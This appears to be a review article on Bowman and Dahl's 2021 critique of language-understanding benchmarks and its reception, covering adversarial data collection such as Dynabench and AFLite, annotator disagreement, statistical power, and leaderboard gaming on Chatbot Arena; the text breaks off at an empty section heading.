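# Reception and influence of Bowman and Dahl's critique of language-understanding benchmarks

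## What Bowman and Dahl argued in 2021

Bowman and Dahl's *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) is a position paper about how researchers test whether computers understand written language. Natural language understanding (NLU) includes tasks such as answering questions about a passage or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are sets of test examples with a rule for scoring the answers. Bowman and Dahl thought this practice had broken down. They proposed four criteria for a good benchmark and argued against a popular alternative, filling test sets with examples that current models get wrong.

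Samuel Bowman, of New York University, was criticising his own work as much as anyone's, because he had helped to build GLUE and SuperGLUE, two prominent suites of language tests. George Dahl worked on the Brain team at Google Research. They released the paper in April 2021 and published it that June in the proceedings of NAACL, a major computational linguistics conference. The paper reports no experiments of its own, and in his 2021 talk of the same title, Bowman told the audience not to expect many new results.

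### How these benchmarks work

These benchmarks are roughly IID, short for "independent and identically distributed". Their builders collect one pool of examples, often by paying crowdworkers (non-experts hired online) to write or label them, and then divide the pool into parts. One example is Cosmos, a set of multiple-choice questions about personal stories from blogs, which Huang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Cosmos QA*. *Commonsense Evidence Generation and Injection in Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that it has 25,262 examples for training, 2,985 for development and 6,963 for testing. A team trains its model on the training examples, uses the development examples to choose settings, and scores the finished model on the test examples. Because all three parts come from the same source, the test score is a good estimate of how the model would do on more examples of the same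 kind, but it may be a poor estimate of how the model would do on anything else.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine such datasets, all in English, with training sets of 634 to 393,000 examples. Teams upload their models' answers to a website, which scores them, partly against private answer keys, and averages the nine results into one number for a public leaderboard.

Bowman and Dahl distinguish a benchmark from the *task* it is meant to measure. In their usage, a task is an abstract skill, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a text. Cosmos is one attempt to measure that skill, using accuracy on a particular sample of questions about a particular kind of English story. Researchers care about the task but can only test a model on a benchmark. There is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task, so researchers can only try to make it a better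 measure.

### High scores and simple failures

By 2021, models had scored above the human baselines on both GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE. The best GLUE average at launch was 70.0. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, paid crowdworkers to take the same tests and put human performance at 87.1. By early July 2019, a model had reached 88.4. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with a harder suite, *SuperGLUE*. They collected about 30 proposals and rejected many, including those that BERT, Google's leading language model of the time, already handled well. Their best baseline trailed humans by nearly 20 points on the final eight tasks. Models closed that gap in less than two years, and the AI Index (2021) recorded Microsoft's DeBERTa at 90.3, against 89.8 for humans.

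Much the same happened on SQuAD 2, a reading test in which about half of the questions have no answer in the passage. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, reported scores of 66.3 for the best model and 89.5 for people. Models had long since passed the human score when Bowman and Dahl wrote.

Sensible researchers did not take this to mean that the tasks were solved. He and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, wrote that their record-setting model was "by no means reaching the human-level intelligence of NLU". Failures were also easy to find. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, took models that did well on MultiNLI, the largest dataset in GLUE, and tested them on pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings, such as "The judge called the lawyer", which does not entail "The lawyer called the judge". BERT got 0% of such pairs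 right. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that beat humans at spotting duplicate questions. It treated "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates, and failed every other pair with that pattern.

Bowman and Dahl argued that, besides inflating claims, flawed benchmarks left newcomers with no trusted way to show that a new method worked and let specialists pick whichever ad hoc test made their method look good. They blamed flaws in the datasets that builders could fix, rather than the IID design.

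### Validity

Bowman and Dahl consider a benchmark valid if a clear win on it is strong evidence that the winner is better at the task. At a minimum, they wrote, the test examples should reflect the full range of language in the chosen domain and plausibly test every skill the task involves. The data should also be free enough of annotation artifacts that no model can approach human scores by a shortcut.

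An annotation artifact is an accidental pattern in the data that reveals the label. The standard example comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which Bowman co-wrote about SNLI, a dataset he had helped build. SNLI tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers saw a photo caption and wrote one new sentence of each type. For contradictions, many used words like "nobody" and "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. As a result, a simple classifier that never saw the caption labelled 67% of the test sentences correctly, compared with the 34% it would have got by always guessing the most common label.

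Bowman and Dahl added that a clear gain on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable dataset for the same task and domain. This is useful to look for, but it is a weak check because it requires a second valid dataset. They acknowledged that they knew of no simple test for validity.

Bowman and Dahl considered several sources of test examples. Naturally occurring text rarely isolates the skill of interest, and even real search queries reflect what users think the search engine can handle. Experts tend to write about phenomena they already study. Crowdworkers provide more variety but also many easy, repetitive examples. Bowman and Dahl proposed combining experts and crowdworkers. Experts could add examples to a crowdsourced test set to fill gaps and cancel out artifacts, or they could step in while the crowdworkers were still writing. The OCNLI project, which built a Chinese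 inference dataset, had tried the second approach on a small scale by paying bonuses for examples that avoided overused words. Bowman and Dahl expected that convincing evidence of validity would be hard to get with any of these approaches.

### Reliable annotation

Some labels are wrong because an annotator was careless or the instructions were vague. Bowman and Dahl thought ordinary good practice could largely deal with both problems, by having several people label each example and piloting the instructions first. They considered honest disagreement between annotators harder to deal with. For example, most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but pedants and regulatory officials have argued that it does, and neither side has made a mistake.

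Bowman and Dahl cited *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019), which found that 20% of examples across several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. In Natural Questions, a dataset built from Google searches, 36% of short-answer annotations differ significantly from the majority answer.

Disagreement can also make a model look better than people when it is not. If six people in ten answer no to the burrito question and the benchmark counts "no" as correct, a person who gives an honest opinion will match the answer key 60% of the time. A model that has learned from the training set how annotators usually answer can choose "no" every time and get full marks. It scores higher because it predicts the most common answer while people give their own, not because it understands burritos better. Taking a majority vote of five people, as Nangia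 and Bowman did for their GLUE baseline, would raise the human score in this example to only about 68%.

Nangia and Bowman's figures support this. Across GLUE, their annotators led BERT by 6.6 points. On the items where all five annotators agreed, the lead grew to 10.2 points, and BERT lost its advantage on two of the three tasks where it had been ahead. Part of this change comes from the selection, since dropping items with split votes tends to favor the humans. But vague instructions probably mattered too. On the duplicate-question task, annotators had only 20 practice examples to learn what the labels meant, while BERT had 364,000. The human baselines also had other weaknesses. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, later pointed out that humans and models were mostly tested on different data in SuperGLUE. On one task,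 the human score came from 3% of the test set.

Bowman and Dahl offered two ways to handle honest disagreement among annotators. Benchmark builders can discard ambiguous examples, or they can keep them and change the scoring, either by accepting any answer that trustworthy annotators support or by having the model predict how annotators' answers are distributed. Discarding is simpler, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand that a test reflect the full range of language. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreements often persist as more people rate an example and as raters see more context, which suggests that ambiguity is part of the language rather than an error in the data. As a partial answer, Bowman and Dahl proposed multiple-choice questions that pair one debatable option with others that are plainly wrong, so that a sound model should still choose the debatable one. Scoring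 against the distribution avoids excluding ambiguous examples, but it requires many more judgments per example.

### Statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size between two models. With a small test set, luck can easily outweigh a modest improvement. One of SuperGLUE's eight tasks has 146 test examples, so one lucky guess raises a model's score on that task by about 0.7 points.

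Better models make this problem worse. Going from 80% accuracy to 81% removes one error in twenty, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%, but the smaller step takes about a hundred times as many test examples to detect. Bowman and Dahl therefore wanted benchmarks that were much harder, much larger, or both, and they saw no clear way to avoid the expense, which could pass $1 million for one large test set. In his 2020 talk *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, an earlier version of the argument, Bowman had wished for 100,000 items or more and human accuracy of at least 99%. Size alone would not be enough, because if 5% of the answer key is wrong, adding examples with the same error rate will not make a difference between 98% and 98.1% mean much.

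### Disincentives for biased models

The remaining criterion concerns social bias. A model can understand language well and still reproduce social prejudice, as people do. Bowman and Dahl included bias because researchers share trained models widely, and a system built for science can quickly end up in a product. They also thought existing benchmarks made the problem worse. Crowdsourced and natural text contains stereotypes, so a model can score higher by relying on them.

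Bowman and Dahl did not think anyone could rid a dataset of bias, or even list all the biases that matter. Their example was caste, a recognised ground of discrimination in India that also affects some hiring in the United States, and that an American researcher could easily overlook. They wrote that deciding which groups to include is partly a political choice, as is deciding not to test for bias at all.

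They proposed leaving the main test unchanged and reporting separate bias tests beside it. SuperGLUE already had one, Winogender, which presents pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun and checks whether the model's answer changes. Bowman reported in his 2020 talk that T5, a leading Google model, was ten times more likely than humans to act on irrelevant gender information. A bad result on such a test is clear evidence of bias, but a good result does not show that a model is unbiased, as the SuperGLUE paper had warned.

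Getting people to report the results was the bigger obstacle. SuperGLUE required every team to run Winogender before seeing its other test scores, but most papers left out their Winogender scores. Bowman and Dahl suggested stricter journal and conference policies, leaderboards that reveal only a combined score, and professional licensing, without settling on any of them.

### What the paper left out and left open

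Bowman and Dahl set aside efficiency (how much computation or data a model needs). They also set aside few-shot learning, in which a model gets only a handful of examples of a task, as OpenAI's GPT-3 had in 2020. They agreed that success with so few examples would be good evidence of ability. But they were interested in reaching excellent performance by any means, and a limit on training data seemed artificial for that purpose.

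The four criteria do not include contamination, where test items appear in a model's training data. Validity could be stretched to cover it, since a memorised answer is a kind of shortcut, but Bowman and Dahl wrote that criterion with annotation artifacts in mind. SuperGLUE's defences were a private answer key and a rule against using the test questions in development. These suit teams that train on the data they are given, but offer less protection when a model is trained on a large part of the web and its makers may not know what was in it.

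Bowman and Dahl believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria. They acknowledged that they did not know how best to bring experts into crowdsourcing and could not name an institution that would ensure that bias tests were built and used.

Bowman and Dahl were more confident that adversarial filtering, which they define as building a test set from examples that a chosen model fails, would not work. The resulting test set can leave out skills that the model has already mastered, and a rival model can top the leaderboard by making different mistakes rather than fewer. They did allow that periodic adversarial competitions, which compare how hard it is to find valid examples that fool each of several systems, could be a healthy addition to an ordinary benchmark.

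## How researchers cited, extended and disputed the paper

Bowman and Dahl's clearest example of the trend they opposed was Dynabench, a website that Facebook's AI researchers launched in September 2020. People on the site write test examples to try to make a model fail, and the model answers them live. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) described the method in full in *Dynabench*, which was released within days of Bowman and Dahl's paper, and both papers appeared at NAACL that June. Kiela and colleagues included a section of objections to their own method that covers much of Bowman and Dahl's critique, though it was not written as a reply.

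### How Dynabench works

Researchers collect examples in rounds, each targeting one or more of the best current models. In the inference task, an annotator sees a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and tries to write a sentence that fits the label but that the model will get wrong. The model answers immediately, so the annotator can see what worked. When the model fails, other people check that the sentence fits the label. The examples that pass go into new test and training sets. Once newer models can handle most of them, researchers start another round targeting those models.

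Dynabench started with four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. The inference task built on ANLI (Adversarial NLI), a dataset from three earlier rounds of the same kind of data collection. Models that scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI scored no higher than 50% on ANLI's second and third rounds.

Kiela and colleagues wanted to test the worst case because they thought it mattered more than the average case, which IID benchmarks measure. A system in a critical setting has to cope with whatever people type into it. In Meta AI's launch post, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), Adina Williams compared a fixed test to an exam that a student can pass by memorising facts, and Dynabench to an oral exam, where the examiner can ask something unexpected. Williams also wrote that the process "cannot saturate". That is plausible as long as people can still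 find mistakes, but a test that stays hard can still rank models in the wrong order.

### Equal models with unequal scores

A numerical example illustrates Bowman and Dahl's central objection. Suppose that models A and B each get 90% of 10,000 examples right and that their errors are independent, so B is no more likely to fail an example that A failed than any other. On a test built from only the 1,000 examples A failed, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%, even though the two models are equally good. If the test were built from B's errors instead, the scores would be reversed.

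Suppose another team improves A by fixing half of its errors without adding new ones. Their model, C, is 95% accurate, the best of the three, but it scores only 50% on the test made of A's errors, 40 points behind B. This illustrates Bowman and Dahl's warning that adversarial tests reward models for being different even when they are no better. They suggested that a team might exploit this by training a new model on text that deliberately leaves out whatever the adversary model (here, A) had learned from.

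Real models do not make independent errors, because they learn from much the same text and some examples are hard for all of them. The real gap should therefore be smaller than 90 points. Kiela and colleagues noted that results on ANLI did not differ dramatically across models, and concluded that this was not necessarily a big problem yet. But a model similar to the adversary will get a low score however good it is. Phang and colleagues (2021) cited both papers and measured this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

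### Dynabench's answers to the objections

Kiela and colleagues conceded that people trying to trick a model may write unnatural text. They proposed mixing adversarial examples with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources, so an evaluation covers both the average and the worst case. In the sentiment task, they also had annotators edit a sentence from a real review, which produced more varied language than having them write from scratch. Mixing mostly meets the objection, but the test is then no longer purely adversarial. The ordinary examples have to satisfy Bowman and Dahl's four criteria by themselves, and averaging scores across the two sets would bring back some of the unfairness to A.

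Kiela and colleagues responded to the concern about dependence on the adversary model by suggesting an ensemble of several models with different designs. The benefit is limited. Suppose the builder keeps every example that A or another model, D, fails, where D is also 90% accurate and makes independent errors. A now scores about 47%, while B, which was not an adversary, still scores about 90%. With ten such adversaries, A would reach about 85%, but the test would contain 65% of the original pool and would hardly be adversarial. If the builder keeps only the examples that every adversary fails, all of the adversaries score 0%. Kiela and colleagues admitted that they could not account for models that did not exist yet, and called this "a very valid criticism". They hoped that a varied ensemble of good models would be close enough, but had no guarantee that it would be.

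Annotators might also fixate on one weakness, so that new models lose skills that earlier rounds tested. Kiela and colleagues recommended scoring models on every past round as well as on any good static test. The static test is the important part, because skills the first adversary model already had may be missing from every round.

A changing test also makes it harder to compare results over time. Kiela and colleagues replied that researchers already cope with this at WMT and SemEval, long-running competitions whose datasets change every year. Nobody expects a translation score from 2014 to be comparable with one from 2016. That is a fair answer to the complaint about inconvenience, and researchers can run an old model on a new test. But if the old model was used as an adversary in building that test, its score will be too low for the same reason that A's was.

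Cost is the weakest objection to adversarial tests. An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool, but thought adversarial tests might also last longer. Bowman and Dahl could hardly object to the price, because their own example of an adequate test set, with 500,000 examples and ten labels for each, would cost more than $2 an example.

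Dynabench also measures how often people manage to fool the target model. In 2021 this rate ranged from 33% for inference to 44% for hate speech. Unlike a model's score on examples selected because it failed them, the rate is not fixed in advance. If the same people attacked several models under the same conditions, the result would be close to the adversarial competitions that Bowman and Dahl recommended. Kiela and colleagues pointed out that the published rates cannot be compared across tasks, because the models and interfaces differed.

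Dynabench kept growing after the critique. In *Dynatask*, Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) counted 24 tasks and 559,229 examples, and introduced a system for setting up new tasks with a short configuration file. The system made the adversary model optional, and the organisers of one large translation competition used the site only to host and score models, so the growth does not show that researchers had accepted adversarial test sets. Bowman and Dahl's discussion also inspired a theoretical paper, *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), according to its related-work section.

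### Bowman's later case against adversarial test sets

In a talk from around 2022, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman went further than the 2021 paper, calling adversarial collection "unfixably broken" as a way of making benchmark test sets. Bowman still thought the method promising for collecting training data, analysing how models behave, and comparing the robustness of a known set of models.

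Bowman's new argument was that a model's absolute score on a test made of its own mistakes is a poor measure of its competence. Any model that ever makes a mistake will score 0% on such a test, and the same is true of people. A careful annotator will sometimes disagree with the majority on a judgement call, as in Bowman and Dahl's burrito example, and would score 0% on a test built entirely from those disagreements despite being competent.

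This is convincing for a test made entirely of one system's failures, which is how Bowman defined adversarial collection in the talk. It is less convincing for the mixed evaluation that Kiela and colleagues had proposed, where "unfixably" seems too strong. A mixed evaluation could report the score on ordinary examples separately and use the adversarial ones only to look for weaknesses, which is roughly what Bowman wanted.

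As an alternative, Bowman recommended "the hard, slow, boring way", in which researchers decide which kinds of language matter, hire careful people to collect a representative sample, and check it thoroughly. Bowman now thought smaller test sets were acceptable, because researchers no longer had to tune a model's training settings so heavily. Pretrained models had also removed the need for a large training set with every benchmark. Both changes make a benchmark cheaper to build, but neither increases statistical power, so this advice works only if the test is hard enough for large differences to show up. Bowman thought adversarial methods could also be useful if unqualified people, rather than a model, served as the adversary, because this would make a test hard without targeting a particular model.

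Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, had already warned that researchers were using adversarial results in ways that made current systems seem less capable than they were. One team, for example, had cited ANLI as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning that annotators had written the examples to fool a model. Kiela and colleagues had similarly treated GPT-3's near-chance score on ANLI as evidence that models were far from human performance.

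Bowman found the same problem with old results. In 2017, researchers showed that adding a distracting sentence to SQuAD passages cut a leading model's score from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, but authors were still citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the NAACL 2021 analysis track, and none tested a model released after summer 2019. The sample is small, and Bowman chose the examples of misleading citations by hand, so this evidence shows that underclaiming happens but not how common it is.

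Bowman also worried that if researchers say a system does not work when the company using it can see that it does, the company may ignore their warnings about bias too. Underclaiming could also leave people unprepared for much more capable systems, including ones that might be catastrophically dangerous. Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the state of the art, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. This advice is easy to follow and would have prevented most of the misreadings that Bowman described.

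Bowman treated this argument as largely independent of whether an adversarial test can rank models against each other, and referred readers to the earlier paper with Dahl on that question.

### Do researchers agree on what the tasks are?

Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) made a different criticism in *It Takes Two to Tango*. They adopted Bowman and Dahl's definition of a benchmark, but objected that Bowman and Dahl assume people generally understand a task in the same way. Two researchers with different ideas of what summarisation involves may disagree about whether a benchmark is valid, even if neither has found a flaw in the data.

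Subramonian and colleagues asked 46 practitioners, most of them academics, to rate how clearly and consistently the field defines eight tasks, on a scale from 1 to 6. Machine translation was rated highest, with an average of 5.26, and natural language inference lowest, with 3.93. Individual ratings for natural language inference ranged from 2 to 6. Teams that built popular benchmarks for the same task also listed different skills their tests were meant to measure. For summarisation, one team emphasised producing new wording and another emphasised knowledge from outside the text.

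The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. It measured whether people *think* a task is well defined, because collecting and comparing their definitions was not feasible. And the score of 3.93 is still above the middle of the scale.

Even so, the criticism seems mostly right. Bowman and Dahl discussed disagreement at length, but only as disagreement about the labels of particular examples. Under their validity criterion, a benchmark should test all the behaviours that "we expect" from a model, but the criterion does not cover cases where researchers expect different things. Adding expert-written examples would not settle this, because the experts would first have to agree on the task. The gap is especially awkward for Bowman because SNLI and MultiNLI test the task with the lowest rating.

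### Measuring whether a test is still adversarial

Adversarial tests also go out of date as models improve. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure called AdvScore to detect this. They give the same questions to people and to models, and then use item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the difficulty of each question and the skill of everyone who answered. For each question, they take the probability that a skilled person answers correctly and subtract the probability that a skilled model does. They then adjust this margin:

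AdvScore = margin ÷ (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discriminability)

Disagreement is how much the chance of a correct answer varies among expert humans, and a high value suggests the question is ambiguous. Discriminability is how well the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. A dataset's score is the average over its questions, and a positive score means people still have the advantage.

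Sung and colleagues tested four datasets. Their own, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and an older trivia set called TrickMe scored 0.13. FM2 and Bamboogle scored −0.07 and −0.21, which means they were easier for models than for people, and they had been since 2022. AdvQA's top score is not surprising, because Sung and colleagues gave prizes to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores. Their timeline also has little data for the early years, with only one model from 2020 and one from 2021.

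AdvScore improves on checking whether one particular model failed, because it compares people with a group of models. It would detect a test that had become easy for models in general. But it does not measure whether the questions cover the task, which was Bowman and Dahl's main worry. Below zero, the formula also oddly gives a worse score to questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones than to questions that do not. This exaggerates the difference between Bamboogle and FM2.

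Sung and colleagues cite Bowman and Dahl for the claim that adversarial datasets need periodic updates, but Bowman and Dahl defended static tests and did not make that claim. The citation shows that people knew the paper, but not that its argument had persuaded them.

### Critiques of leaderboards

Other critics focused less on how builders choose test examples and more on the effects of ranking models. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) argues that leaderboards reward only a higher rank, while people who use a model also care about its size, speed, energy use and fairness. Suppose a simple model scores 78% on a task, a somewhat better one 81%, and a huge one 92%. A small, fast model that scores 85% might be exactly what many users need, but researchers have little reason to build it because it would not top the leaderboard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted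 leaderboards to require figures for these other qualities so that users could make their own rankings.

Their paper came before Bowman and Dahl's, which cited it but set efficiency aside. Dynabench adopted the idea. Thrush and colleagues describe how its leaderboards can combine accuracy with speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, using weights that the user chooses.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, criticized claims about what benchmarks cover. Their title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, with rooms for carrots and for tall things. They considered it similarly absurd to claim that GLUE measures general language understanding. GLUE's builders had picked tasks partly for practical reasons, such as licensing and file formats, and not from any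 theory of what understanding requires.

Raji and colleagues quoted Bowman and Dahl on the difficulty of formalising validity and thanked Bowman for comments on a draft. But they rejected the idea of fixing general benchmarks, arguing that the solution to the museum's problem "is not to add more rooms". They preferred tests of concrete, well-defined tasks, along with audits, error analysis and adversarial testing. Their argument runs parallel to Bowman and Dahl's and borrows one point from it. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Bowman and Dahl wanted each benchmark to cover a specific task, language variety and kind of text. That aim is more modest than GLUE's, although they hoped it would lead to a "comprehensive" understanding of everyday text within those limits.

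*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) later examined who can game a ranking. It studied Chatbot Arena, a popular site where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Bowman and Dahl had not discussed this setting, but Singh and colleagues draw directly on their paper, citing it on the danger of relying on a single leaderboard and for a standard that almost repeats the 2021 validity criterion.

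Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had measured ratings that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be, on average, about 20 points too high. Bowman and Dahl's four criteria do not cover this problem, because a company could do the same thing with a valid, carefully labelled test.

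Access to data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received less than a third between them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Companies can therefore tune their models to a test even if, like the Arena, it receives new prompts from users every day. Several of the paper's authors disclosed that they work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

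## What experiments and theory found about adversarial test data

Bowman and Dahl objected to using adversarial data in test sets to compare models, and experiments on test sets mostly support their objection. Many studies examine whether adversarial data is good for training. That question is largely separate, because a skewed set of hard examples might teach a model a great deal and still be an unfair test. The training results are mixed, and look better when people collect data over many rounds.

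### Filtered test sets

The most direct test of Bowman and Dahl's claims is *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, which Bowman wrote with Jason Phang and two others. They mainly studied AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from an existing dataset. AFLite doesn't require anyone to write new examples, so they could try 18 adversary models.

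AFLite uses an adversary model, such as BERT, to find and remove easy examples from a dataset. Researchers train the adversary on a small part of the training data, then use it to convert every example into a list of numbers that reflects the features it has learned. They train many simple classifiers on these numbers, each using a random subset of the examples. If enough of the classifiers label an example correctly, AFLite removes it as easy. The process repeats on the remaining examples until a round removes very few. Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite to filter the evaluation set by the same rule, using classifiers trained only on training examples. The first round alone usually removed more than half of the evaluation set.

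They applied this to SNLI, MultiNLI, Cosmos QA and Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. For each dataset, they used each adversary in turn to filter the evaluation examples, then scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

Filtering the test data with a stronger adversary model made the test harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. After filtering with a large DeBERTa model, the strongest of the 18 models, none scored above 45%, while guessing would have scored about 33%.

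The ranking of the models depended on which adversary was used for filtering. Strong adversaries scrambled the order on SNLI and MultiNLI. On the two multiple-choice datasets, where most models stayed well above chance, the better models still tended to score higher, but their exact order varied.

Phang and colleagues pointed out that some of this could be noise. On the most heavily filtered inference sets, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%. If 500 examples were left, each score would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points, enough to reorder many of the models by chance. If so, the test is uninformative rather than biased, but still a poor way to choose a model.

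When Phang and colleagues scored a model on a test set filtered with that same pretrained model, it typically fell several places in the ranking. The weakest models had little or no room to fall, but no model ever rose. Noise does not explain this, because chance alone should have moved some of the middle- and lower-ranked models up. This is a smaller version of the unfairness in the earlier example of two equally good models.

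Filtering also favoured examples with disputed labels. Five people had labelled each evaluation example in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed about the surviving examples. Agreement was consistently high for the examples removed in the first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggested scoring models against the full distribution of human answers, one of the options Bowman and Dahl had proposed. Using several adversaries together might spread the unfairness across models, but filtering would still favour disputed examples because all the adversaries selected for disagreement.

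There is much less evidence about examples that people write to fool a model. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models scored at about chance, while RoBERTa-large, the adversary for those rounds, scored markedly below chance. Phang and colleagues saw similar signs in AdversarialQA, a reading test built with three adversaries. But their 18 models included only two of the adversaries used to build these datasets, and they declined to draw strong conclusions. The case against Dynabench's method is therefore weaker than the case against filtering. Phang and colleagues still thought adversarial tests could be useful if researchers compare a wide range of models and do not judge a test's difficulty by the adversary's score.

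### Comparing models at each level of difficulty

In 2023, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo proposed a partial fix in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*. They would replace the single average score with a curve showing a model's accuracy at each level of difficulty. An item's difficulty is how often a set of earlier models got it wrong.

Suppose a model answers 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones correctly. If 80% of the original test is easy, the model scores 88%. If only 40% of an adversarial version is easy, it scores 74%, although the model has not changed. Anyone who knows the two accuracies and the original mix can calculate the original 88%.

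This works only if the adversarial items at each level of difficulty are a fair sample of the original items at that level. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the idea on three image datasets. On one, CIFAR-10, a network scored 69.1% on an adversarial set. They used the network's curve to estimate a score of 76.4% on the original distribution, and the measured score was 76.7%. The estimates were less accurate when they also rebalanced the image categories. In one case they estimated 78.8% and measured 75.0%.

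The method cannot recover a model's real ability from a test made only of that model's failures, because the model scores zero on every item and reweighting zeros still gives zero. It also helps little when annotators invent unusual examples that were never in the original pool. It works best on a test whose builders added more hard items without targeting a particular model, a much milder practice than the one Bowman and Dahl criticized.

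### Adversarial data for training

Researchers also hoped that training on a model's mistakes would make later models more robust. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and earned the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled the model. The project involved 984 people, 741 of whom wrote questions. It took seven months and cost about $50,000.

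Kaushik and colleagues then trained several models on either adversarial or ordinary data, in equal amounts. The models trained on adversarial data usually did better on other adversarial tests. For example, RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher on three earlier adversarial test sets when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions.

Training on ordinary questions usually gave better results on other tests. The researchers tried 12 outside datasets, covering subjects from biomedicine to film plots. BERT did significantly better on nine of them when trained on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on six of those nine. A notable exception was DROP, a test of numerical reasoning on which adversarial training often gave better results, but DROP's builders had also used an adversary. Adding the new questions to an existing training set narrowed the gap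 but did not give adversarial data a clear advantage.

In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers who wanted a bonus had reason to ask about something else. Bowman and Dahl had feared this loss of coverage.

Models trained on a random sample of all the questions the adversarial writers produced, including failed attempts, usually did better than models trained only on the successful questions. On a biomedical test, BERT scored 23.5% after training on the successful questions, 30.3% after training on the random sample, and 35.1% after training on ordinary questions.

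That study targeted fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, asked what would happen if people kept writing adversarial examples over many rounds as the model was updated. To make 20 rounds affordable, they used only ten passages, all from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books. Crowdworkers wrote sentences that did or did not follow from a passage. One group tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. Each group produced 550 sentences a round before checking.

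Wallace and colleagues scored the models on about 1,000 examples that experts had written without trying to fool a model. Models trained on ordinary data did better after the first four rounds, consistent with the one-round study. By round 20, the model trained on data from the group with the updated adversary made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judged them the better value in the long run.

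The 20-round data was also more varied. It had 25,600 different two-word sequences, compared with 23,300 in an equally large sample of ordinary data, and its sentences were less alike. It also contained fewer annotation artifacts: a classifier given the new sentence without the passage guessed the correct label 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary data.

Wallace and colleagues cited Bowman and Dahl's worry about lost diversity, but their results show that adversarial collection need not make data narrower. When the target model keeps changing, writers have to keep finding new ways to fool it. However, Wallace and colleagues kept every sentence that passed their label checks, including those the model had answered correctly, which a test built only from failures would leave out. Varied wording also does not guarantee coverage of every skill that a task needs. Bowman and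 Dahl's worry therefore looks too pessimistic about long-running collection of training data, but the study does little to answer it for test sets.

The extra rounds made models better at reasoning about those ten passages, but there was no sign that the models had become better at inference in general. On two outside inference tests, including the word-order test that McCoy and colleagues had used against BERT, all the trained models did about as well as the model that Wallace and colleagues had started with.

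### How much can repeated rounds achieve?

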